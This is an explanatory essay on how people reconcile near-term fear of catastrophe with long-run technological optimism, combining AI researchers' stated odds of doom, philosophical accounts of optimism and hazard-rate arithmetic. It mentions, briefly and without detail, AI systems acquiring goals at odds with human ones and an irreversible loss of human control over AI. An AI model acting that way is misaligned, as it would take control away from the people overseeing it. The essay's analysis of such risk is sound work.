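# Near-term pessimism about catastrophe and long-run optimism about technology

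## The two attitudes and why they seem to conflict

Many people who study or build new technology expect it to make the distant future very good, with far less disease and poverty and far more knowledge than today. Some of the same people fear that technology will cause a global disaster within a few decades. Philosophers who write about human extinction, futurists, and the heads of some artificial intelligence companies have held this combined view. Observers often find it incoherent, or suspect that its holders do not really believe one half of it.

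Suppose a researcher thinks the arrival of advanced AI has a 90% chance of going well and a 10% chance of ending in human extinction or some equally permanent ruin. She spends her career on the second possibility. She describes herself as an optimist, but when people ask about her work, she explains how everyone might die.

Real people hold views close to this 90/10 case. Rohin Shah leads the team at Google DeepMind that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In 2019, when he was a doctoral student, Shah was interviewed for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. With some discomfort, he put the chance of things going well without extra safety work at "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe". In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Shah said that the arguments for catastrophic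 misalignment, in which AI systems acquire goals badly at odds with human ones, make it plausible enough to justify a significant effort against it, though they do not make him expect it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Fortune (2023) that his guess was "things will go really well", with perhaps a 10% or 20% risk that they would not. In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well".

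### The terms

A catastrophe is a global disaster, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar definition in *Existential Risks*, covering threats that could cause extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. A recoverable catastrophe is one after which civilisation can regain its earlier level and go on developing.

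The number of deaths does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential or recoverable. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be recoverable if the survivors rebuilt their industry over two centuries. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown could be existential even if it killed relatively few people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without better safeguards, they will "permanently lose control of it", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He added that most people could then die. On the definition above, this loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if most people lived.

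Bostrom also separates a risk's scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. The everyday word "pessimist" covers all three, which causes much of the confusion about the combined view. The researcher in the 90/10 case fears a catastrophe of the greatest possible scope and intensity but thinks it is unlikely.

A transition is a period in which a new technology changes what people can do to the world and to each other. Nuclear weapons brought one, and advanced AI may bring another. Amodei was describing such a period when he wrote of "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

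A credence is the probability that a person gives to a specific claim. Shah's 90% has been attached to three different claims. The interviewer asked about things going well by default. AI Impacts' summary attached the 90% to a narrower claim, that AI systems will not cause human extinction by working against people in pursuit of their own goals. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, attached it to AI systems being "safe". Someone could reasonably give 90% to the claim about extinction and much less to things going well, since AI that never worked against people for its own goals might still help a government start a war. All three wordings assume no additional safety work of the kind Shah does, so his credence with that work included was presumably higher.

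In these discussions, the near term means the next few decades. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The long run means the centuries and millennia after that. A long-run question might be whether people in the year 3000 will live well. Near-term pessimism and long-run optimism therefore concern different periods, but they are not independent, because if humans went extinct in 2040, no one would be alive in 3000.

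### Three complaints in one charge

People who call the combined view inconsistent may be objecting to its probabilities, or to the feelings or actions of those who hold it. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

The complaint about probabilities is that nobody can forecast both a wonderful future and an early end. The usual labels encourage this complaint because they come in pairs and seem to be alternatives. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that a Threads user asked whether Amodei was an "AI Doomer", an "AI Hyper" or both. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei told an interviewer that he was the one who was really optimistic about AI. He spoke of his father, who died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% only three or four years later.

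This complaint fails against the 90/10 case because 90% and 10% add up to 100%. It would succeed against someone who gave 90% to a good long run and 30% to an existential catastrophe before then, because those outcomes exclude each other and their probabilities cannot sum to 120%. An outsider often cannot tell which kind of view a speaker holds. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has said that he is optimistic about the doom scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He can also think a good outcome likely if "pretty high" means 15%, but if it means 60%, his optimism must be of some other sort.

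The emotional complaint is that people who express both attitudes do not sound frightened enough. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described Amodei as giving that figure "blithely". Elon Musk, who has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, said in 2025 that AI would most likely be good, and that if it was not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, and many people encountered such estimates for the first time. Axios compared their reaction to that of airline passengers who hear Boeing's head of safety say, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

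Calm cannot contradict a 10% credence in extinction, because a feeling is neither true nor false. People who object to the calm must be treating it as evidence that the speaker doesn't really believe the 10%, since anyone who did would be afraid. But Axios suggests that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, whereas outsiders hear it as a failure rate. That may well explain the tone, but it also weakens the optimistic half of the view, because if the 10% is loose, the 90% is equally loose. Shah acknowledged this when he said that 90% felt "way too confident" for a future nobody can predict. Habit probably matters too, because people who have worked on a danger for ten years no longer feel it afresh every day.

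How gloomy a speaker sounds also depends on who is listening. Shah called himself an optimist compared with other researchers in his field, and perhaps a pessimist compared with the general public. Bergal, writing for readers who follow that field, called Shah's 90% estimate "unusually large".

The complaint about actions is the most serious of the three, and critics make it from opposite sides. Some ask why people who fear a technology keep building it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said of Amodei that "he is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'", and could think of only two explanations, dishonesty or a sense of superiority. Salon (2024) made the same complaint about the investor Jaan Tallinn, who had warned that the race to build AGI could kill everyone on Earth but had also put $25 million into Anthropic and led its $124 million funding round.

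Others look at private finances. The journalist Tom Chivers combines the two attitudes. His median expectation is that AI boosts the economy enormously, with a "non-trivial tail risk" that it kills everyone. Betting against the stock market would therefore lose money in the likely case and be pointless if everyone died. The economist Tyler Cowen replied, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), that worriers could keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if prices fall below a set level. He argued that many disaster scenarios pass through a stage of visible trouble in which the holder could cash in. Few worriers buy such options, and Cowen suspects that deep down they do not expect things to turn out so badly.

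His point has some force against a person who fears a catastrophe that would arrive slowly, through working markets, but none if the end would come without warning. Unchanged behaviour is also a poor sign of disbelief in general. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites research finding that people who know they will soon die hardly change their spending, apart from medical costs. The same essay quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom on a computer scientist who put the chance of human extinction within about ten years at 99%, then avoided the question of whether he was saving for retirement. Bloom's suspicion is reasonable when someone claims 99%, but it doesn't apply to the 90/10 case, because someone who gives 90% to survival has every reason to keep a pension.

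It can also seem puzzling that the researcher devotes her career to a disaster she thinks so unlikely, but the size of the loss can justify effort that the probability alone would not. Engineers who investigate air crashes, for example, expect nearly every flight to land safely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the choice of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's welfare. Even with the probability of doom set at 1%, to match LeCun's low estimates, the planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid the risk. That figure depends on the model's assumptions and concerns what a whole society should spend, so it doesn't show whether one more career would lower the risk at all.

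### What "optimist" may report

Part of the dispute is about what "optimist" means. When the researcher calls herself an optimist, she may mean that a good outcome is more likely than not. She may mean that the transition has a high expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Or she may mean that the future will be good if humanity survives.

Her 90% credence makes a good outcome more likely than not, but the expected value of the transition also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Let the gain from a good transition count as 1, measured against a world in which the transition never happens, and let an existential catastrophe count as a loss of *L*. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × *L*, which is positive as long as *L* is below 9. If she counts extinction mainly as the death of everyone alive, she might put *L* at 5. If she adds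 all the generations who would never live, she might put it at 20 or far higher, and she would then rather humanity did without the transition, even with a 90% chance of success. The conditional forecast does not depend on *L*. The case has only two outcomes, so survival guarantees the good one, and this would still be true if her credences were 30% and 70%.

| Credence in good outcome / existential catastrophe | Loss *L* (gain = 1) | Expected value | Chance of good outcome, given survival |
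|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 5 | +0.4 | 100% |
| 90% / 10% | 20 | −1.1 | 100% |
| 30% / 70% | 0.2 | +0.16 | 100% |

There is a serious argument for the kind of weighing in the bottom row, where extinction counts for less than the gain it is set against, though it may look perverse. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive now will die anyway without great advances in medicine, so each of them stands to lose a few decades and to gain very much more. Considering only their interests, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In a note to the version he posted online, he warns that the analysis leaves out other important factors, including the impersonal perspective, which aims to make existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible.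 Someone who followed his reasoning could expect disaster and still favour developing superintelligence, and could call that position optimism.

Most real forecasts also need more than two outcomes. If the researcher gave 60% to a good future, 30% to a mediocre one and 10% to existential catastrophe, her forecast of a good future conditional on avoiding catastrophe would fall to 60 ÷ 90, or about 67%.

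### Possible reconciliations

There are at least five ways to hold the two attitudes together, and a person may rely on several at once. The optimism and the pessimism may be of different kinds, as when someone expects a bad outcome (descriptive pessimism) but decides to work for a good one (prescriptive optimism). Disaster may be likely enough to matter but still less likely than not. The disaster may be recoverable, so that a splendid millennium follows a terrible century. The danger may be temporary, with a hazard rate (the chance of existential catastrophe in a given period, if none has come before) that starts high and later falls permanently, a pattern called the time of perils. Finally, warnings may lead people to reduce the danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Pichai is hopeful for roughly this reason, since he thinks humanity is more likely to rally against the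 risk as it rises.

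## What people mean when they call themselves optimists

Jason Crawford writes essays in praise of technological progress on his blog, The Roots of Progress. He used to describe himself with phrases such as "paranoid optimist" and "short-term pessimist, long-term optimist", the second of which is close to the combined view. In *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism* (2020), he decided that none of these was quite right and replaced them with a distinction that came out of a conversation with Tamara Winter and Trevor McKendrick.

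Descriptive optimism is the expectation that an outcome will be good, or that things are moving in the right direction. Facts can prove it wrong. Crawford is optimistic in this sense about some subjects but not others. In 2020 he was mildly optimistic about efforts against the coronavirus and fairly pessimistic about American politics. Prescriptive optimism is the decision to work for good outcomes, whether cheerfully or grimly. Crawford thinks a person can make that decision whatever the facts are.

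Crawford doesn't explain what was wrong with "short-term pessimist, long-term optimist", but the distinction suggests a reason. The phrase combines a forecast for the short term with another for the long term, while Crawford's forecasts vary by subject and the optimism he considers constant is not a forecast.

He thinks descriptive optimism on its own can make people complacent, because they come to assume that progress will continue by itself. People who are also prescriptive optimists will make ambitious plans. Those who expect the worst and work for the best anyway need "grit, determination, and fighting spirit".

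Prescriptive optimism is a decision to bring about a good outcome. A decision is neither true nor false, so no forecast of disaster can contradict it. A person can think catastrophe is 99% likely and still spend her life trying to prevent it. If she called herself a prescriptive optimist but did nothing, her inaction would be evidence against her claim. But someone who is certain that nothing she does will make any difference cannot sensibly decide to bring about a good outcome, so prescriptive optimism requires believing there is at least a small chance that effort will help.

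### Pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will

Crawford found an older form of his distinction in the French writer Romain Rolland, who praised combining a pessimism of the intelligence, which sees through every illusion, with an optimism of the will. Rolland admired a courage that "does not need to hope to undertake and to succeed to persevere". According to Viewpoint Magazine's *Pessimism of the Will* (2020), Rolland wrote these words in a 1920 review of Raymond Lefebvre's novel *The Sacrifice of Abraham*.

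The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci took up the phrase in April of that year, in an article addressed to anarchists, as workers in Turin moved towards a general strike. He gave it a more specific meaning than it usually has now. His pessimism was the judgement that poor and scattered workers could not make a revolution by themselves, and his optimism was the building of a disciplined party to lead them. Viewpoint Magazine complains that people have since detached the motto from these questions of organisation and turned it into something like a classroom poster.

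Gramsci did not think pessimism was useful in itself. In *Against Pessimism*, Gramsci (1924) warned that it was weighing on the ablest militants and might be the greatest danger the movement faced. After the fascist regime imprisoned him in 1926, he found a limited use for it. In a 1929 letter to his brother Carlo, which Doğan (2024) quotes in *Luxemburg and Gramsci*, he explained that he always imagined the worst that could happen to summon all his willpower against it. He dismissed the moods of pessimism and optimism as vulgar and banal.

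Gramsci was also wary of a consolation that closely resembles near-term pessimism joined to long-run optimism. Defeated socialists could tell themselves that they had lost for now but that history was on their side. Gramsci accepted that this belief had given beaten movements patience and cohesion. But he called it an act of faith, a substitute for religious providence, and thought it made people passive when intellectuals adopted it as a considered philosophy. He may have shared the belief to some degree. Doğan argues that Gramsci's optimism lay partly in his faith that capitalism must end, which would make part of it a forecast.

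In 1933, months after Hitler became chancellor, Gramsci told his sister-in-law Tatiana Schucht that he no longer thought in the way the motto describes. He wrote that he had not decided to surrender, but he could see no concrete way out and had no reserve of strength. Rolland had described people who could act without hope. This one letter from a sick prisoner can't show that such people don't exist, but it suggests that people may need to see something useful to do to sustain their will, even if they don't need good odds of success.

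### Optimism as a duty

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that optimists shouldn't make forecasts. In a 1991 lecture included in *All Life is Problem Solving* (2001), he described himself as an optimist who knows nothing of the future and "makes no predictions". He was optimistic about the present, because he believed that people in the West lived in the best social world there had ever been and were unusually eager to reform it. He denied that there was any law of progress and would not even call progress likely. He said that the Soviet Union still had thousands of enormous bombs and that humanity might be wiped out tomorrow, but that a far better future was also possible.

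Some of Popper's listeners told him that everyone who is optimistic about the present is also optimistic about the future. He replied that past success offers hope and an incentive because it shows that similar success is not impossible.

Karl Popper wrote in *The Myth of the Framework* that "it is our duty to remain optimists", in a passage reproduced in Quote Differ's *David Deutsch misquotes Karl Popper's The Myth of the Framework*. He argued that everyone contributes to the future, so everyone shares responsibility for it and has a duty "not to prophesy evil but, rather, to fight for a better world".

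Popper was making a factual claim about the present and a moral claim about how to act. A forecast of disaster contradicts neither, though a historian could dispute the first by pointing to a better society and a philosopher could deny the second. Popper had praised Britain's stand in 1940 in a 1958 paper, and had written that people must defend freedom even when their chance of success looks tiny.

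Popper's position supports the combined view less than it first appears to. If nobody can predict history, nobody can predict a wonderful long run, and someone who says disaster is likely may also be making the kind of prophecy he rejected. His main target was the claim that history must go a certain way, such as the supposed proof that socialism was coming. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 60% chance claims much less than that. Still, Popper thought it wrong even to infer from present trends what will happen tomorrow, and a forecaster who followed him would have to discard much of her evidence.

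### Claims about what is possible

Other optimists do make claims about the future, but only about what could happen.

The physicist David Deutsch holds that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge. In *The Principle of Optimism*, an excerpt from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he presents this as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". When people try to improve something and fail, he argues, it is because they "did not know enough, in time", never because progress has met a fundamental barrier.

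The words "in time" make Deutsch's principle compatible with almost any disaster. Suppose that a pandemic kills most of humanity in 2060, and that scientists could have made a vaccine with ten more years of research. This would not contradict the principle, because only a disaster that no attainable knowledge could have prevented would contradict it. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a disaster was of that kind, since they would have to rule out prevention by knowledge nobody has. The principle therefore can't be used to predict whether people will avert a particular danger by a particular date.

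Deutsch distinguishes his principle from his expectations. In the journalist John Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan asked whether he was still optimistic. Deutsch defended the principle, then added that he was also optimistic in the sense of expecting progress to continue. That second claim is an ordinary forecast, and evidence of a coming disaster would count against it. He also told Horgan that his greatest worry was weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies.

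The economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize for work on the sources of technological progress, prefers a form of optimism that depends on good policy. He arrived at it while discussing a paper on natural resources by Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff, which found that annual extraction had grown a hundredfold or a thousandfold over two centuries, yet prices had shown no long-run tendency to rise. Someone at the meeting asked how this fitted with the danger of climate change. In *Conditional Optimism*, Romer answers that the progress only seems effortless, and that it happens because people keep inventing better ways to extract things. Under bad policies, they will invent harmful things just as readily, such as cheaper ways to extract fossil fuel.

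Romer distinguishes complacent optimism, the feeling of a child waiting for presents, from conditional optimism, the feeling of a child who wants a treehouse and realizes she will need wood, nails and other children's help. Pinker (2018) repeated the comparison in *Enlightenment now*. Romer's condition is that governments adopt policies that start modestly, grow over time and steer inventors towards beneficial discoveries. His example is a tax on greenhouse gases that begins very low, with a commitment to raise it steadily. Inventors would then start looking for ways around the tax long before it became expensive. He concludes that if governments do this, people can end extreme poverty and start to reduce the damage they do to nature.

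Some people who call themselves optimists mean that things will go well if governments follow good advice. Someone can believe this and still forecast climate disaster, because she may expect governments to ignore the advice. Her forecast would contradict the belief only if she expected disaster even if governments followed the advice. A complacent optimist is easier to refute, because he expects things to go well whatever anyone does.

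Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define existential hope as the chance of an event after which the future has much more expected value than before, rather than as an attitude. They call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. It is the opposite of an existential catastrophe, which they define as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value.

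One of their examples is a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Suppose the takeover reduces the future's expected value from 90 to 5, which makes it an existential catastrophe. If people do escape and the value returns to 90, the escape is a eucatastrophe, and until then the slight chance of it is an existential hope. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses the idea as a natural inverse of existential catastrophe and asks how useful it will be in practice. One reason for doubt is that even a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as an existential hope.

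A worse outlook can leave more room for hope in this sense. If a good future is worth 100 and an existential catastrophe 0, a 60% risk of catastrophe gives an expected value of 40, and an event that removed the danger would raise it to 100. With a 2% risk, the same event would raise the value only from 98 to 100, too small a gain to be a eucatastrophe. A forecast rules out existential hope only if it leaves no chance of a great improvement.

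### A forecaster at 60%

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 60% and still calls herself an optimist. Whether she is one depends on what she means by "optimist".

| What she means by "optimist" | Is it true of her? |
|---|---|
| She expects the century to pass without a catastrophe | No, she thinks one more likely than not |
| She expects the long run to be good | Possibly, if she thinks civilisation would recover from most of the catastrophes she fears |
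| She has decided to work for a good outcome | Yes, if she is actually doing so |
| She thinks well of the present and accepts a duty to improve on it | Yes, though Popper would object to her forecast |
| She expects good things whatever people do | No |
| She expects things to go well if a stated condition is met | Yes, if her 60% mostly reflects doubt that it will be met |
| She thinks all evils are due to insufficient knowledge | Yes, if her fear is that the knowledge will come too late |
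| She sees some chance of a very great improvement | Yes, unless she thinks the other 40% holds nothing much better than today |

The answer in the second row depends on some of the catastrophes in her 60% being recoverable. If all of them were existential, she could give a good long run a probability of at most 40%.

Suppose someone calls herself an optimist about technology but puts the chance of a near-term catastrophe at 60%. Most of what is true of her could still be true if she put it at 95%. In ordinary speech, though, an optimist about the century expects it to go well, so she should give her estimate when she calls herself one.

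### Whether prescriptive optimism changes the subject

A critic may say that prescriptive optimism removes the conflict with pessimism only by changing the subject. When a family asks a surgeon about a patient's chances and she replies that she will do everything she can, she may be sincere, but the family still doesn't know the chances. In the same way, someone who is asked whether humanity will survive the century and talks about her determination hasn't said whether she thinks it will.

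Crawford can reply that he does give a forecast, separately. He keeps the two kinds of optimism apart so that nobody will mistake his determination for a forecast, and he says plainly that his forecast for American politics is poor. Popper would defend changing the subject. He thought people should ask what they ought to do to make the world a little better, rather than what will happen, because they can influence the future. That is a reasonable priority for someone with a real chance of affecting the outcome.

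These replies show that the prescriptive optimist isn't being evasive, but they don't defend the combined view, which includes an expectation that the long run will be good. Someone who is determined to work for a good future but has no idea whether it will come holds only part of that view. Crawford's optimism seems to require more than determination. In *Why pessimism sounds smart* he argues that no proven technology can sustain economic growth indefinitely, so optimism often requires believing in breakthroughs that nobody can yet specify. That belief is a prediction, and it needs its own evidence.

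### How likely the condition is

A reader raised a different objection to conditional optimism in a comment on Crawford's essay. The reader was optimistic as long as other people made the necessary effort, but noticed that this raised the question of whether to be optimistic that they would. For example, an engineer may be almost sure that a dam will hold if the town repairs it. If the town has no money or intention to repair it, her optimism should not reassure the people who live below the dam.

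The complaint is correct about the overall forecast, which depends on how likely the condition is to be met as well as on what follows if it is. But the conditional claim is still useful when people can bring the condition about. The engineer has told the town what to pay for, and the child who wants a treehouse knows to look for wood and nails. "Things will go well if nothing goes badly wrong" is also a conditional claim, but it gives people nothing to act on and could hardly be false. An optimist who states her condition more precisely runs a greater risk of being wrong about it, but her optimism is more useful to other people.

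Romer's condition is fairly precise, and he did not claim that governments were about to meet it. He was willing to bet that nations could coordinate their policies without much trouble once the United States took the lead. He wrote that getting it to lead would be difficult, and that the country might be stuck for some time, like the richest child in the neighbourhood complaining that there is no point in trying to build a treehouse.

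## Which probabilities can be held together

A conditional optimist makes a forecast about the long run when she says how likely her condition is. If she also gives a probability of near-term disaster, we can check with simple arithmetic whether the two numbers are consistent.

### Limits on a pair of forecasts

An existential catastrophe rules out a good future afterward, so the chance of a good future at some date *T* cannot exceed one minus the chance of an existential catastrophe before *T*.

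Human extinction this century and people flourishing in a thousand years cannot both happen, so their probabilities cannot total more than 100%. Someone who gives 50% to the first and 70% to the second exceeds that limit by 20 points. A forecaster who gives them 15% and 80% stays within it, with 5 points left for everything else, such as a later extinction or a mediocre future.

Her forecast is coherent but bold. She thinks that if humanity survives this century, there is a 94% chance (80 ÷ 85) that people will be flourishing nine centuries later. Even if she is sure that survivors would flourish, the risk of extinction over that period can average no more than about 0.7% per century. She therefore needs a reason to expect the risk per century to fall to less than a twentieth of its present level.

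A similar rule applies to dates. Every catastrophe before 2050 is also a catastrophe before 2100, so the risk by 2050 cannot exceed the risk by 2100. A forecaster who gives 10% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 obeys the rule, but her figures imply that if there is no catastrophe before 2050, the risk over the next half-century is only about 2% (2 ÷ 90). If that seems too low to her, she should change one of her figures.

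The limit on good futures doesn't apply to disasters that people can recover from. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilisation collapsing by 2100 at 50%, according to *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of reducing existential risk. Rees could still think there was a 70% chance of a good future by the year 3000, as long as he thought at least two in five of those collapses would be followed by recovery and a good future by then.

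### Several transitions

An optimist may have only one transition in mind, such as the arrival of advanced AI, and give it a 90% chance of going well. If she expects four more like it, each also with a 90% chance, and the five are independent, the chance that all of them go well is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With ten, it is about 35%. To be 90% confident that all five will go well, she would need to be about 98% confident about each.

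The transitions may not be independent. Perhaps the same institutions will manage all five, and if they are good enough for one, they are good enough for the rest. In the extreme case, either all five go well or all five fail, and the overall chance of success is 90%. At the other extreme, no two transitions can both fail, so the probabilities of failure add up to 50% and the chance that all five go well is 50%. If a forecaster means that each transition has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones went well, the overall chance is 59% however the transitions are linked. But she should ask whether people who had already managed three would still have only a 90% chance with the fourth.

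*Universal Doomsday* (2013) extends this multiplication to a large number of civilisations, each facing *N* independent threats. For each threat, it assumes that the share of civilisations that survive is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The average is one half, so the initial chance of surviving all *N* threats is 1 in 2ᴺ, or about 3% for five threats.

That result depends heavily on how one counts threats. Splitting "pandemics" into "natural pandemics" and "engineered pandemics" brings the list to six threats and halves the estimated chance of survival, although the world is no more dangerous. The same problem affects anyone who gives every item on a list a similar probability without asking how much each item covers.

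### Hazard and survival

Many dangers last for a long time and have no clear moment at which people have got through them. For these, it is easier to use the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before it. Let *h*₁ be the hazard in the first century, *h*₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. The survival probability for *n* centuries is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

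For example, if the hazards in three successive centuries are 10%, 5% and 2%, the chance of surviving all three is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%.

Adding the hazards gives 17%, slightly more than the true risk of 16%. The difference grows as the hazards do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an irreversible loss of human control over AI, gives the probability of catastrophe from a continuous hazard as 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the period. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. The paper also takes a 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and converts it to a total hazard of about 1.39. A total hazard can be greater than one because it isn't a probability.

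The same paper distinguishes danger that builds up over time, which it calls state hazard, from danger that comes with each advance, which it calls step hazard. Every month in which a powerful AI model exists adds state hazard. Training a stronger model with unknown properties adds step hazard, and the amount depends on how far the technology advances, not on how long that takes. Multiplying the chances for five transitions treats all the danger as step hazard, whereas a fixed risk per century treats it all as state hazard. The difference matters in the long run because there may be only a limited number of dangerous steps in an unlimited number of centuries.

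*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) states mathematically that, under a constant hazard, the chance of surviving another period is the same however long something has already survived. At a constant risk of 1% per century, a civilisation that has survived for five thousand years is no safer than it was at the start.

People can easily misjudge how quickly the chance of survival falls under a constant hazard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the same model for AI systems that must complete every part of a long task. If the chance of failure per minute of work is constant, the tasks a system completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The same ratio holds for civilisations. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years and an 80% chance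 of lasting about 2,200.

### Surviving for ever

Asking whether humanity could last forever is a good way to find out which patterns of risk allow a very long future. People can be optimistic about the long run without believing that humanity will last forever.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applies the survival formula to anything that can be lost permanently, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. If the yearly chance of loss stays constant and above zero, however small, the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

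The hazard must therefore fall fast enough. As long as no single hazard is 100%, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero if and only if the sum of all the hazards is finite.

If the sum of the hazards is infinite, the chance of surviving *n* centuries shrinks to zero as *n* grows. This is because 1 − *h* is never greater than *e*^(−*h*), so the chance of survival is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the first *n* hazards. If the sum is finite, there is some century after which the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that century is at most their sum, so people who reach that point have a better than even chance of lasting for ever. People have some chance of getting that far, because it takes only a finite number of centuries and none of them is certain to end in catastrophe.

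Even if the hazard per century approaches zero, the chance of surviving for ever can be zero. If the hazards in successive centuries are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows. If the hazards fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is one half.

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, according to *High risk, low reward*. If the risk per century starts at one in six and halves every century, the risks add up to 1/3, and the chance of surviving forever is about 70%. Nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries. With a constant risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving forever would be zero.

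| Time survived | Constant 1% per century | Starts at 1/6, halves each century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 99% | 83% |
| 10 centuries | 90% | 70% |
| 100 centuries | 37% | 70% |
| 1,000 centuries | 0.004% | 70% |
| For ever | 0% | 70% |

Someone who expects a constant 1% hazard is far less worried about this century than someone who expects the falling hazard. She also gives humanity a better chance of surviving to any date within about the next 3,500 years, but a worse chance of surviving to any date after that. A person can therefore be more pessimistic than someone else about the near term and more optimistic about the distant future, if she expects the danger to fall quickly.

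Eubanks gives an example in which people's actions halve the hazard each year. A hard drive has a 50% chance of failing each year. Its owner adds a copy of the data every year, keeps the copies in separate places and replaces any that fail. In the tenth year, she loses the data only if all ten drives fail, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. The data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever, even though the chance of losing them in the first year alone is 50%. But Eubanks points out that any constant chance of losing every copy at once, such as from a giant comet hitting the planet, reduces the chance of the data lasting forever to zero.

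The same is true of the falling hazard in the table. If a risk of one in 10,000 per century never went away, humanity could not last forever, but it would still have about a 64% chance of lasting 100,000 years, which should be long enough to satisfy most long-run optimists.

### When nobody knows the hazard

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows the hazard. In practice she will be unsure of it, and her uncertainty changes the long-run forecast.

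*High risk, low reward* uses 20% per century to represent a pessimist's view of existential risk and 0.1% to represent an optimist's. Suppose someone gives each figure a credence of 50% and thinks that whichever is correct will hold in every century. Her estimate of the risk this century is the average of the two, about 10%.

If the hazard is 20% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 11%, and if it is 0.1%, the chance is about 99%. She considers the two hazards equally likely, so she should put the chance of survival at their average, 55%. She would get only about 35% if she used the average hazard, 10.05%, but she doesn't think the hazard is 10.05% in either case.

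| Centuries survived | Chance of getting that far | Same chance at a known 10.05% | Credence in the 20% hazard, for survivors | Risk in the next century, for survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 44% | 9% |
| 5 | 66% | 59% | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 55% | 35% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 50% | 12% | 1% | 0.3% |

The last two columns show the reason for the difference. A civilisation is much more likely to survive ten centuries if the hazard is low. People who have survived that long would therefore have good evidence that their hazard was low all along, and would put the risk in the next century at about 2%.

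Long survival can justify a lower estimate of the danger without reducing the danger itself. If the true hazard is 20%, it is still 20% after ten safe centuries, and the survivors have been lucky. Similarly, an engineer who can't tell whether a bridge is sound or rotten should grow more confident that it is sound with each year it stands, even though it isn't getting stronger.

Uncertainty of this kind therefore gives only limited support to the combined view. It lets someone put the risk this century at 10% without expecting the same risk in every later century. But her 55% comes almost entirely from the 50% credence she gave to the low hazard at the start. The probability she assigns to permanent survival is still zero, because both hazards she considers are constant. To raise it, she would have to give some credence to a falling hazard. For example, if she gave 30% to the hazard that starts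 at one in six and halves every century, and the rest to constant hazards, it would be about 21%.

### How people's stated probabilities break the rules

People often give probabilities that break these rules, sometimes just because of how the question is worded. The best-known example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone.

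The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, though both can't happen unless the suspension does.

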